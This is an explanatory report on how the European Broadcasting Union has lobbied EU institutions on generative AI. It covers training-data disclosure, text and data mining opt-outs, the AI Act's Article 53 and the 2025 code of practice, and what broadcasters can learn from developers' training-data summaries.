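# The European Broadcasting Union's lobbying on generative AI, training data and copyright

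## What is the EBU, how does it lobby, and on which rules?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is the association of public service media in Europe and nearby countries. Public service media are broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the public, such as the BBC, Germany's ARD or France Télévisions. The EBU is best known for the Eurovision Song Contest, but it also negotiates sports rights for its members, runs news and music exchanges between them, and lobbies governments on their behalf.

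Much of that lobbying happens in Brussels, and part of it now deals with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. Broadcasters own a lot of such material. The EBU's requests to the European Union concern disclosure of training data, broadcasters' control over their content, copyright reform and labels for AI-made media. These requests relate to two EU laws, the 2019 copyright directive and the 2024 AI Act.

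### Members, offices and staff

The EBU was founded on 12 February 1950 in Torquay, England, according to the UIA yearbook entry *European Broadcasting Union (EBU)*. It has 115 member organisations in 57 countries, plus 33 associates in Asia, Africa, Australasia and the Americas. Older papers give 113 members in 56 countries, and two decisions of June 2026 probably explain the difference. The Catalan broadcaster 3Cat joined under a new category for broadcasters that serve a large autonomous linguistic community (EBU, 2026). CBC/Radio-Canada became a full member after the EBU opened that status to some broadcasters outside Europe (EBU, 2026). To qualify, a broadcaster's country must be an observer at the Council of Europe, and the country's public media system must meet the Council's core standards.

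The EBU has members in 57 countries. The EU has only 27 member states, so at least 30 of those countries have no minister in its Council and no members in its Parliament. Since Brexit, the EBU has been one of the remaining ways for a broadcaster like the BBC to influence EU lawmaking.

The EBU is an association under Swiss law with its seat at Grand-Saconnex, just outside Geneva (*Privacy Notice for Groups and Communities*). Its lobbying team is based in Brussels and works with the legal department. Richard Burnley is Legal & Policy Director, and the EBU's guide to member services names Wouter Gekiere as Head of European Affairs. François Lavoir, Senior EU Policy Adviser, spoke for the EBU in May 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and specifically on consent requests under data protection law (EBU, 2026). Michele Evangelista, senior legal counsel, has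 written on the EBU's blog about copyright principles and AI developers.

EBU staff outside the legal team also speak about AI. "AI companies are inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences," said Luis Jiménez, head of business development at Eurovision News, the EBU's news arm, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). He was speaking at a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva, so this was not a request to EU lawmakers.

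The EBU lobbies openly. In the guide, it presents its lobbying to members as a way to save money, since outside lobbyists can charge up to €500 an hour. On AI, it promises to protect members' interests while the EU writes and applies its rules, and to bring members together on open questions such as web scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

An elected Legal and Policy Committee sets the EBU's strategy towards the EU and can formulate official positions, according to the EBU's *64th Legal and Policy Committee Meeting* (2022). An undated profile, AALEP's *European Media Governance*, adds that the EBU bases its position papers on general consensus after close consultation with all members. If that still holds, the papers will tend to contain requests that are acceptable to all of its more than one hundred broadcasters, some with huge archives to license and some with small ones.

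According to AALEP, the Brussels office lobbies the Commission and members of the European Parliament (MEPs), while the national broadcasters do most of the lobbying of the Council, through their own governments. Members also approach MEPs directly. WDR, the largest broadcaster within ARD, met the German MEP Axel Voss about copyright and generative AI on 18 July 2025, without the EBU.

The EBU's *EU Affairs* says that the organisation also works with other media organisations. A joint letter is weaker evidence of what the EBU wants than a paper it wrote alone, because the EBU had to agree on the wording with partners whose interests differ from its own.

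### Owners and users of copyright

The EBU says public service media invest €20 billion a year in original European content, but it doesn't give a breakdown or say which year the figure is from. Alongside this figure, it calls its members "both copyright holders and copyright users". Most of what is distinctive about its position on AI follows from this dual role.

Broadcasters hold rights in news reports, documentaries, drama and decades of radio. EU law also gives them a separate right in recordings of their broadcasts. EBU members broadcast in more than 150 languages, and developers of speech or language models have good reason to want this material because carefully edited speech in languages with few speakers is hard to find elsewhere.

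A programme usually contains material that other people hold rights to, such as a licensed song, agency footage, a clip from a football match or a script whose author kept some rights. The broadcaster has paid to show this material, often in one territory and for a limited time, and cannot pass it on to an AI company unless the contract allows it. This is one reason the EBU defends what it calls contractual flexibility, the freedom of owners and users to negotiate how, when and where a work appears. A rule that forced broadcasters to license everything they air would cause them problems, as would one that made every use of a work more expensive.

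EBU members also use AI. The guide offers them help with it from strategy to production and distribution, and the EBU's technologists look for uses at each stage of making and distributing programmes. The EBU's *Top 10 Legal and Policy downloads of 2025* (2025) summarises its submission to a Commission consultation on generative AI as covering the challenges to the media and calling for rules that let public service media benefit from the technology. The EBU is therefore unlikely to ask for a ban on training, which could limit the tools available to its members.

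### What the Transparency Register can tell

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission run it together (data.europa.eu, *Shining a light on EU decision-making*). The EBU was registered by September 2020, when it gave its number, 93288301615-56, in a reply to a Commission consultation on democracy (EBU, 2020). Its current entry and the copy on LobbyFacts, a site that two campaign groups run, would not open, so the EBU's category, declared costs or budget, staff, accredited lobbyists, listed EU files, head office and Commission meetings remain unverified.

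Registrants may list a subsidiary's base instead of their real headquarters. Google, for example, appears as an Irish organisation (Kergueno 2026, *Who really has the EU's ear*). A Belgian address for the EBU would therefore not contradict its Swiss seat.

Financial declarations are more likely to mislead. Since September 2021, organisations that represent commercial interests have declared what they spend on EU lobbying, while non-commercial ones declare their whole annual budget and need not give a lobbying cost. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database from Transparency International's EU office, carries a warning that comparisons between the two groups are "factually misleading". The EBU manages media rights for 12 sports and produces Eurovision. If it registers as non-commercial, its declared budget will include those activities and won't show how much it spends on lobbying overall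 or on AI.

The data also comes from the registrants, and LobbyFacts cautions that it may be unchecked. Lobbyists often update their entries only once a year, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides for journalists.

News Media Europe, an association of news publishers that represents over 2,700 news brands, is an example of a commercial entry. According to LobbyFacts' *News Media Europe*, it declared lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999 for 2023, with three full-time lobbyists and three people holding passes to the Parliament. The same record lists 22 high-level Commission meetings since November 2014. Two of them concerned AI, both with the cabinet of Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president. The first, on 27 November 2023, was about the AI Act and media, and the second, on 22 April 2024, was about AI and copyright. Yet the association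 doesn't include AI in its list of the main EU files it works on, so such a list is not a reliable guide to what an organisation lobbies about.

The two associations are only partial allies on AI. In a submission on the state aid rules for public broadcasters, News Media Europe (2026) objected to the broadcasters' "uncontrolled expansion into neighbouring markets", meaning free text news online. The EBU's committee had discussed the same dispute in 2022, under the title "Attacks by Press and Commercial Sector against PSM Online".

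Lists of meetings are the most useful part of the public record, but they are incomplete. The European Court of Auditors found that the register's website leaves out individual meetings with MEPs. For the Commission, LobbyFacts could collect only meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general until January 2025, when meetings with other officials with management functions were added. The EU wrote the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, so any meetings the EBU had with the middle-ranking officials who drafted it need not appear anywhere. MEPs must now publish their meetings, but Kergueno notes that they often log an organisation under a name other than its official one, which makes searches unreliable.

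With that caution, the EBU does appear in the Parliament's logs of meetings on AI. It held an event on AI with Voss on 6 December 2024, according to MP of the Week's *Axel Voss* (2026), a third-party copy of the official data. It also took part in meetings on 6 May and 1 September 2025 about the report Voss was preparing for Parliament on copyright and generative AI. Both meetings were very large. The September record links to 121 register entries, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and News Media Europe, so the EBU's attendance is evidence of interest but very little evidence of influence.

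On 3 March 2026 the EBU met Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP in charge of the bill to amend the AI Act. This looks more like a conversation, because MP of the Week's *Michael McNamara* (2026) lists no other organisation in its entry for the meeting. The log does not record what the EBU asked for.

Other meetings had nothing to do with AI:

- In January 2025 a Commission unit consulted the EBU on guidelines under the European Media Freedom Act, as a request for documents by Papaevangelou shows.
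- On 14 October 2025 the EBU and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE discussed radio spectrum and media pluralism with an MEP, according to MP of the Week's *Diana Riba i Giner*.
- On 4 February 2026 the subject was the Digital Networks Act, a telecoms bill, in MP of the Week's *Laura Ballarín Cereza*.
- On 4 May 2026 the EBU attended a dialogue on audiovisual rules that the European Commission (2026) organised.

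A register entry covers all of these files together, so even a correct figure for the EBU's lobbying spending would not show how much went on AI.

### The mining exception and the opt-out

A developer training an AI model copies works when it downloads, stores and processes them. Under EU copyright law, this copying needs either the owner's permission or an exception.

AI developers rely on the text and data mining exception in the EU's copyright directive, Directive (EU) 2019/790. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. It does not mention training generative models, which few people outside the field were thinking about when the EU adopted the directive, and lawyers still dispute how much of that training the exception covers.

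The exception has two versions. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders (the people and companies that own copyright or a related right) cannot opt out. The directive's preamble includes public broadcasters' archives among the heritage institutions, so some EBU members can use this version themselves.

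Article 4 matters more for commercial AI. It lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, for any purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders get no payment, but Article 4(3) lets them opt out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner". For content on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable, and the preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Many sites use robots.txt, a small file with instructions for web crawlers.

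The default therefore favours the developer, because a broadcaster that does nothing in effect leaves its website open to mining. If it does opt out using a robots.txt file, the file applies only to the site that hosts it, and clips of the same programme may also appear on video platforms and other people's pages. An owner who has opted out also cannot tell from outside whether a developer has complied.

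### Article 53 and the code of practice

The AI Act at least partly addresses that last difficulty. Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Two of these duties concern copyright.

Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3). A developer that ignored an opt-out already risked a lawsuit from the owner, and under the AI Act it can also be in breach of a regulation that the Commission enforces. According to the preamble, the duty applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. This reading is ambitious because a copyright law normally covers only acts within its own territory.

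Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the Commission's AI Office. Almost all of the later argument is about how much detail is sufficient. Under the preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. It should name the main data collections and describe the other sources so that copyright owners can enforce their rights, but it should also protect trade secrets. These two aims conflict, because a list of every work would help the owners most but also reveal the most about how a company builds its models. The Act does not require such a list.

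Both duties extend to open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the preamble, the AI Office does not check training data work by work. A broadcaster that believes a developer copied its programmes unlawfully still has to prove it in a national court.

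The code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary and subordinate to these rules. Providers that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under Article 53, and those that don't must use other adequate means. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the code as adequate in August 2025, but under its own terms, signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code also cannot change copyright law, so signing will not help a provider if a court decides that its kind of training falls outside the mining exception.

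The copyright rules may change. Parliament voted for new ones on 10 March 2026, Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported, though only the Commission can propose a law. In September the Commission opened a consultation that covered the use of protected content in AI, among other matters, and ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks after it closed, Germany and ten other member states called for new copyright rules, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026).

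## What did the EBU ask for while the AI Act was being written?

In February 2020, the Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence set out options for a future law and invited comments. The EBU (2020) responded on 10 June. In a summary a week later, the EBU (2020) asked for transparency and accountability in AI and for measures against built-in bias. It also wanted assurance that other companies' AI systems would not hinder public service media. The summary does not mention copyright in training material.

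The EBU was more specific about data. It wanted its members to have access to the data that other companies' platforms collect when people watch members' programmes there, and argued that existing competition rules could not secure this access. In February 2020 the EBU (2020) had raised the same problem with WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. It also asked WIPO whether copyright law should have an exception for AI training, but did not answer the question itself. Its example was a broadcaster using shared data to tailor content to its audience. At this point the EBU seems to have thought of its members more as AI users who lacked data than as owners of material that developers would copy.

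### The 2021 paper on copyright

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EBU finished a position paper on AI and copyright on 31 May. The EBU (2021) wrote the paper for a survey that was part of a study for the Commission's copyright unit, not in response to the proposal.

The EBU (2021) warned that AI training may infringe the reproduction right, which is an owner's exclusive right to authorise copies of a work. It wanted lawmakers to consider how owners earn money from creative work, especially when other companies use that work to launch new services.

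The main uncertainty was whether the mining exception covers training, since the copyright directive defines mining as analysis that generates information. Software that counts how often newsreaders use a certain word clearly fits that definition, but software that learns from thousands of scripts to write a new one fits less clearly, because it produces a creative work rather than information about the scripts. Eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, the EBU leaned towards a narrow reading, on which mining seems "limited to the production of information". But it only asked the legislators to clarify whether the exception covers all training on lawfully accessible data, whatever the purpose, and whether it covers training for creative output.

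The EBU was cautious about payment too. If the study recommended a licensing scheme for mining, the EBU first wanted to know which uses would need a licence and how the scheme would work. That makes sense for organisations that could be buying licences as well as selling them.

The EBU wanted an opt-out method that owners and users would find practical and easy to use. The directive requires owners to reserve their rights in an "appropriate" way, and the EBU complained that owners could not tell what this meant in practice. It suggested, for example, combining machine-readable technology with licences or other contracts. Presumably the technology would signal the reservation to crawlers, and the contracts would set terms for developers who still wanted the material.

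EBU members were united against a central register of opted-out works, whether European or national. They thought it would be hard to set up and expensive to run and keep current. Their objection is understandable, since broadcasters put out new material every hour and often own only some of the rights in it. But the EBU did not discuss one advantage of a register, which is that it could attach the opt-out to the work itself, including copies on other people's websites. A broadcaster's own robots.txt file cannot do this.

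The EBU also objected to an opt-out that would apply only to commercial mining. An opt-out under Article 4 also applies to non-commercial mining, except for the scientific research that Article 3 allows even when a rightsholder has opted out. Limiting the opt-out to commercial mining would broaden the exception, because more people could copy the work without permission.

The EBU wanted to leave moral rights to national law, which varies a lot between countries. These rights, such as an author's right to object to the distortion of a work, might give authors another way to keep their work out of training. Arguing more as a user of AI than as a copyright owner, the EBU warned that treating every use as an infringement, even where a system produces nothing creative, would probably prevent innovation.

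The EBU opposed new rights in AI output for the time being. It argued that copyright depends on human authorship, so output made without human involvement should have no copyright, and that changing the law could blur the boundaries between different kinds of rights. It was open to a new, short-lived right to protect investment in such output, but only after a study of the economic evidence.

Broadcasters may also have needed a new right less than other media companies did. The EBU explained in the same paper that a broadcaster gets rights in a broadcast by transmitting it, without any test of originality. An AI-made programme would therefore get some protection once it went on air. The EBU resisted making investment a condition for such rights. That condition could have made its members' existing rights harder to claim.

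The EBU asked for clarity on data mining and opt-outs but otherwise sought no changes to the law. It did not ask developers to disclose their training data, although copyright owners need some information about that data to check whether an opt-out has worked.

### The position on the proposed Act

The EBU's short position paper *AI Act* (9 September 2022) deals with the Commission's proposal. The EBU supported the general approach of basing the rules for each system on its risk, but thought the high-risk category was too wide. It did not want systems that generate text, images, sound or video to count as high-risk by default. It argued that editors at public broadcasters review the output and take responsibility for it.

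The EBU had a similar worry about biometric systems, which identify or classify people by physical features such as the face or voice. Broadcasters use such software to suggest archive tags and to recognise politicians and celebrities in footage. The EBU also gave recognising monuments as an example, although monuments have no biometric data.

On transparency, the EBU asked for flexible rules that would not spoil programmes that use AI visual effects. People often start watching halfway through, so it is hard to say when a viewer is first exposed to an effect. The EBU made all these requests as a user of AI, and it was still not asking for anything on developers' training data.

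### The final negotiations in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still going through Parliament. MEPs then added a duty for providers of generative AI to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. In June 2023 they adopted their version of the law by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of its position. The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission followed. The EBU set out its priorities for those talks in *AI Act* (2023), a statement of 2 October.

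According to the EBU, media organisations faced a dilemma. If they allowed training on their content, AI products would give people better information, and products that cited their sources could help people find the original. But AI companies could build a business on reprocessing news that others had paid to make. If AI assistants became the default way to get information, broadcasters would lose audiences and revenue, which the EBU called "a huge risk of cannibalization".

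The dilemma is real, but the EBU did not separate training from search. A model trained on a news archive usually cannot trace a sentence back to a particular article. Links and credits come mainly from products that search the web when a user asks a question. A broadcaster could therefore refuse training but allow search if developers offered separate controls.

Some public and private media had already blocked ChatGPT's crawler. They could not check whether OpenAI's models used their content, because OpenAI had stopped naming its training datasets when it released GPT-4, citing competition and safety. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2023) had described the same weakness in the opt-out generally.

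The EBU supported Parliament's disclosure clause, calling it "a step in the right direction", and offered to help make it "actionable and practical". It did not propose wording or say how detailed the disclosure should be.

The EBU was less happy with Parliament's position on biometrics. The Commission had proposed banning police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Parliament wanted to extend the ban to other users. It also wanted to ban identification in recorded footage, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission. Broadcasters' archives contain a lot of footage from public places, and the EBU warned that the wider ban could inadvertently affect the automated tagging and archiving of this footage.

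### The competition reply of March 2024

The AI Act did little about the risk that AI products would replace broadcasters, and the EBU raised it again in a Commission consultation on competition in generative AI. In the summary of its reply of 11 March 2024, the EBU (2024) argued that generative AI could strengthen online platforms as intermediaries between the media and the public. It said that virtual assistants and answer engines, which reply to a question with a written answer, could become "comprehensive media hubs", giving people less reason to go to a broadcaster's own site or app. The EBU wanted policies that would encourage innovation and let public service media benefit from it.

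News Media Europe (2024) was blunter in its reply to the same consultation. It saw a market already tipping towards the big technology companies and worried about partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Mistral. The EBU's summary focuses more on access to audiences than on who dominates the market for models.

### How the requests compare with the adopted text

On the EBU's smaller requests, the Act is a mixed result:

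| EBU request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| A practical, machine-readable opt-out (2021) | Providers must identify and respect opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technologies where needed, but the Act sets no standard format |
| No automatic high-risk status for generative systems (2022) | Generative systems have no such status; it depends mainly on what a system is for |
| A narrower high-risk category for biometrics (2022) | Remote identification and classification by sensitive traits are still high-risk |
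| Flexible transparency rules for programmes (2022) | For deepfakes in artistic and similar works, a notice that does not hamper enjoyment is enough, but it is still due by first exposure |
| No biometric ban that affects archive tagging (2023) | The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement in public places, and there is no general ban on identification in recordings |

The wider ban therefore did not cover archive tagging. But software that recognises faces in old footage might still count as high-risk remote identification unless the broadcaster can show that it poses no significant risk.

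The EBU's 2021 question about the mining exception remained open. *Recital 105* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) acknowledges that developers may use mining techniques extensively to train generative models, which makes it harder to argue that mining and training are unrelated. But it also says that any use of protected content needs permission unless an exception applies, and it does not settle how far the mining exception goes.

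During the negotiations, Parliament wanted generative AI providers to summarise their use of training data "protected under copyright law". The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers of all general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", so they don't have to work out which material copyright protects. Discussing an earlier draft in May 2023, Quintais explained that a complete list of protected works was impossible because the threshold for protection is low, ownership varies from country to country, works need not be registered, and ownership data is poor. The broader wording also helps broadcasters because it avoids any argument over whether their separate rights in broadcasts count as copyright.

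The EBU had supported a disclosure clause in October 2023, and the Act contains one, so by that measure it succeeded. But it had also complained that media organisations could not find out whether a model used their content, and a summary may not solve that. Recital 107 allows a developer that trains on a huge public collection of web pages to name only the collection in its summary. A broadcaster would learn that the developer used the collection, but not necessarily which of its own pages or programmes were in it.

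The EBU's descriptions of the duty became less accurate over time. On 13 March 2024, when Parliament approved the Act, the EBU (2024) wrote that providers would have to "shed some light on the data used to train their models", which was a fair description. After the Act was officially published on 12 July, a month after the EBU's strategic paper on generative AI (2024), Wouter Gekiere, the head of the EBU's Brussels office, said in an EBU statement (2024) that it required providers "to disclose the data used to train their models".

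Taken literally, this is wrong, because providers only have to publish a summary of the training data and can keep the data itself secret. Gekiere may also have been thinking of the technical documentation, which must include where the training data came from. But providers only have to give that to the authorities, on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The summary covers only training, so Gekiere also overstated its reach in adding that broadcasters would gain greater transparency on how AI systems use their content. When an assistant fetches a news article to answer a question, the duty doesn't apply unless the developer also trains on the article.

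Other rightsholders described the duty more precisely. On the day of Parliament's vote, 18 organisations, not including the EBU, described it as a "sufficiently detailed summary of the works used" in SAA's *EU AI ACT Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024). Even this slightly overstates the duty, because the Act mentions content in general, not individual works. The signatories also saw that much would depend on the template for the summary, and they asked for a formal role in drafting it.

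Creators' and rightsholders' groups were less enthusiastic about the Act than the EBU in early 2024. On 31 January, the EBU (2024) welcomed the Act as a milestone, but also wanted the EU to assess how generative AI affects the media and to develop responses. The next day, a coalition of over two hundred organisations called the Act's duties "light-touch" and "a minimum basis" in IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024). CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024) lists 19 European and international signatories, and the EBU is not among them.

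### Did the EBU cause the disclosure clause?

The match between the EBU's request and Article 53 is weak evidence of influence, because many others wanted the same thing and some of them asked earlier. MEPs had agreed on a disclosure clause by 28 April 2023 (TechCentral, *EU wants copyright rules for generative AI*, 2023), five months before the EBU's statement. Quintais attributes the idea to growing calls for transparency, including one from authors and performers and another from Communia, which campaigns for the public domain and often opposes rightsholders in copyright debates. Communia wanted creators to know about the use of their works so they could decide whether to opt out.

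This broad support continued during the negotiations. In their *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (October 2023), Creative Commons and Communia backed transparency but opposed a duty to list every item of training content. The Finnish law firm Turre disliked Parliament's clause and, in *The EU jeopardises copyright system in an artificial intelligence hysteria*, attributed it to "strong lobbying efforts" by rightsholder organisations in general.

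In July 2023, twelve organisations of publishers, authors, producers and music companies also called Parliament's proposal a step in the right direction, in IFPI's *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (2023). They went further than the EBU did in October by asking that developers keep detailed records of the works they used, and that the law presume a developer had used a work if it failed to keep such records. The Act contains no such presumption. The EBU did not sign the statement, and its members would have had some reason to hesitate, because broadcasters that develop their own AI tools could have faced the same rules.

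The timing also weakens any claim that the EBU influenced the rules on biometrics. A Council draft had already removed biometric classification from the high-risk list in July 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*. The EBU published its objection two months later, and the final Act put part of the category back.

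In its public statements on disclosure, the EBU endorsed a clause that MEPs had already drafted and proposed no wording that could be traced into the final law. The EBU may have influenced the text in private, or helped to keep the clause in it by adding public broadcasters to the clause's supporters, but its public statements don't establish either.

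## What did the EBU seek from the code of practice and the training-data summary?

The AI Act left much of the detail of its copyright duties to the code of practice and the Commission's template for the training-data summary. Work on both started in summer 2024, just after the EBU set out its requests on generative AI.

### The strategic paper of June 2024

The EBU's news, technology, digital and legal communities jointly produced *Generative AI and Public Service Media* (2024), published on 11 June 2024. It is probably an agreed position rather than just a staff paper, because the agenda for the EBU's *71st Legal and Policy Committee meeting* (2024) in May includes final approval of an "AI joint committee paper".

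The EBU called for a coordinated approach in three areas: data use, source attribution and display, and prominence and verification. *European Broadcasting Union*, a profile on the digital policy site Digital Watch, gives more detail on each. It dates from 2025 or later, so its wording may differ from the 2024 paper's.

The EBU wants media organisations to control whether and how developers train on their content. It says they should be able to negotiate conditions, find out how AI companies use their material and receive "due remuneration". In 2021 the EBU had been much more cautious about payment. "Control" could mean either an opt-out that works, which EU law is already meant to provide, or a rule that developers must ask permission first, which would probably need a new law.

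The EBU wants AI products to credit the media whose content informs an answer and to link to the original. It also wants media companies to help write the guidelines for how sources appear on screen, and it wants trustworthy and diverse media to be easy to find. It supports the removal of illegal or misleading material and the use of shared verification tools such as C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

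Eric Scherer, who chaired the EBU's News Committee, said in the EBU's announcement that the paper included "some red lines", but did not say what they were. The most likely one is control over training, which Digital Watch says media organisations "must" retain, but this is a guess.

Only the requests on data use had much to do with the code's copyright chapter or the summary. Article 53 deals with copyright compliance and training content, so it was unlikely to secure credits in chatbot answers or prominence for public service news. The EBU was already looking to other laws for some of these. In *Do the Next Right Thing* (2024), a two-page list of requests from March, it asked for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms, to cover virtual assistants.

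### How outsiders could influence the code

The Commission's AI Office began with a public consultation, which closed on 18 September 2024. COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the campaign group's completed form, contains the questions. The AI Office asked what a copyright policy should include, and offered options such as getting permission from owners, removing opted-out works and handling complaints. It asked which technologies could identify opt-outs, whether for a whole website, for a single work or through a service that collects opt-outs in one place. It also asked which categories of data source the summary should describe.

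The AI Office received more than 430 replies. Nearly 1,000 participants then joined the drafting, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They worked in four groups chaired by independent experts. After each draft, they could comment in a meeting or in writing within two weeks. AI developers could comment in the same ways and also attended separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them an extra chance to object.

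Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the code's three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The AI Office wrote the template for the training-data summary itself, alongside the code, and took comments on its preliminary ideas until 31 January 2025.

### No public EBU submission

No EBU reply to the 2024 consultation, or comment on the three drafts or the template, appears to be public. Whether the EBU was one of the nearly 1,000 participants is also unconfirmed.

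The EBU's ten most downloaded policy papers of 2025 include a contribution to a "consultation on Generative AI". This appears to be the EBU's March 2024 submission on competition, which matches the description, rather than the missing reply. The EBU sent that submission months before work on the code began.

The EBU followed the subject internally. At a meeting of its copyright experts in June 2024, staff presented the results of a members' questionnaire on AI and copyright, and ARD explained its approach, according to the EBU's *Intellectual Property Group* (2024). The Federation of European Publishers presented TDMRep, a machine-readable format for opt-outs. The EBU's *Intellectual Property Group* (2025) lists a briefing on EU copyright and AI policy in February 2025, between the second and third drafts of the code. By September, the EBU's *Intellectual Property Group* (2025) included links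 for members to the final code and template. Only members can read the presentations, so outside readers can't learn from them what the EBU wanted changed.

Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, published a log of his meetings. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes eight technology companies, among them OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and a few rightsholders, including the German news agency dpa and a music publishers' confederation. The log doesn't list the EBU, but two entries have no name, and it leaves out meetings the Commission hosted.

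Some associations have a much clearer public record. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, keeps a public list of its comments on all three drafts and on the template. The EBU made its most visible request for AI standards in this period outside the process, in May 2025, when its News Integrity campaign invited technology companies to develop standards directly with news organisations.

### The copyright chapter

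The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025. Its copyright chapter, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, sets out five measures for companies that sign.

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to put their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone in the company responsible for it. The code only encourages them to publish a summary, so a broadcaster may never see the policy.

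Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, signatories that crawl the web for training data must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The measure helps newspapers with subscribers more than public service media, whose news is usually free to read. A broadcaster's video player may have a technical barrier that limits viewing to one country, but it is less clear how the measure would apply to a copy of the same programme on a site that has not been recognised as an infringer.

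Measure 1.3, the most important one for broadcasters, covers opt-outs. Signatories must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They must also respect other machine-readable formats, including metadata inside a file, but only those that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks that include AI companies.

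These conditions matter because a broadcaster's robots.txt file has no effect on a clip that someone reposts elsewhere. An opt-out in the clip's metadata can stay with it unless someone removes it, but signatories don't have to look for one until a format meets the conditions. Communia had recommended supporting both kinds of signal and creating a public registry of opt-outs. The code doesn't create a registry, which suits the EBU because it opposed one in 2021.

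Two smaller parts of Measure 1.3 are useful to broadcasters. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and offer automatic alerts when it changes, so a web team can keep its robots.txt file current. The code also encourages, but does not require, companies with a search engine to ensure that opting out of training doesn't directly harm a site's search listing. This matters because a public broadcaster needs to appear in search results.

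Measure 1.3 covers only crawling by signatories or on their behalf, which leaves a large gap because developers can also obtain data that others scraped for their own purposes. The code notes that copyright law still applies to such data, but signatories don't specifically promise to check whether the original crawler respected opt-outs.

Measure 1.4 requires signatories to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough. The measure could stop a chatbot from reciting a long passage of a documentary script. It does much less about a chatbot that retells a broadcaster's news in new words, because copyright protects the wording of a report and not the facts in it. It also does not require the chatbot to name the broadcaster.

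Under Measure 1.5, signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints. They must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. But complaints must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which can be hard for someone who doesn't know what the developer copied. A broadcaster's server logs may show that a named crawler ignored the broadcaster's robots.txt file, but not that a developer got the same articles from another company's dataset.

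In the summer of 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither made these commitments.

### What a broadcaster can learn from a summary

The Commission published its template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025. Unlike the code, the summary is mandatory. A developer must describe its data by type of source, including public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated synthetic data, and explain what it did to respect opt-outs.

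A developer that scraped websites itself must name its crawlers, state when it collected the data and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Suppose a public broadcaster blocked a large developer's crawler from its news site in January 2024. The developer later publishes a training-data summary for a new model. The developer scraped 3 million domains between 2022 and 2025, so the summary lists 300,000 of them.

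If the broadcaster's domain is on the list, the broadcaster knows that the developer scraped its site, but not which articles the developer took or how many. It also can't tell whether the crawl happened before or after January 2024, so the summary doesn't establish that the developer ignored the opt-out. If the collection had ended in 2023, the broadcaster would at least know that the crawl took place before its block.

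If a broadcaster's domain is missing from the list, the broadcaster learns very little, because its site could be one of the other 2.7 million. Large news sites have a good chance of being listed because they contain so much text. A small broadcaster, or a regional service with its own domain, has a worse chance, even if its articles are valuable because its language is rare.

The developer may also have used a public dataset such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The summary must name large public datasets, and anyone can search Common Crawl's index by domain. The broadcaster could therefore find out which of its pages are in the archive, which is more than it would learn from the domain list. But developers usually filter such archives before training, so the model may not have been trained on a page even if the archive contains it.

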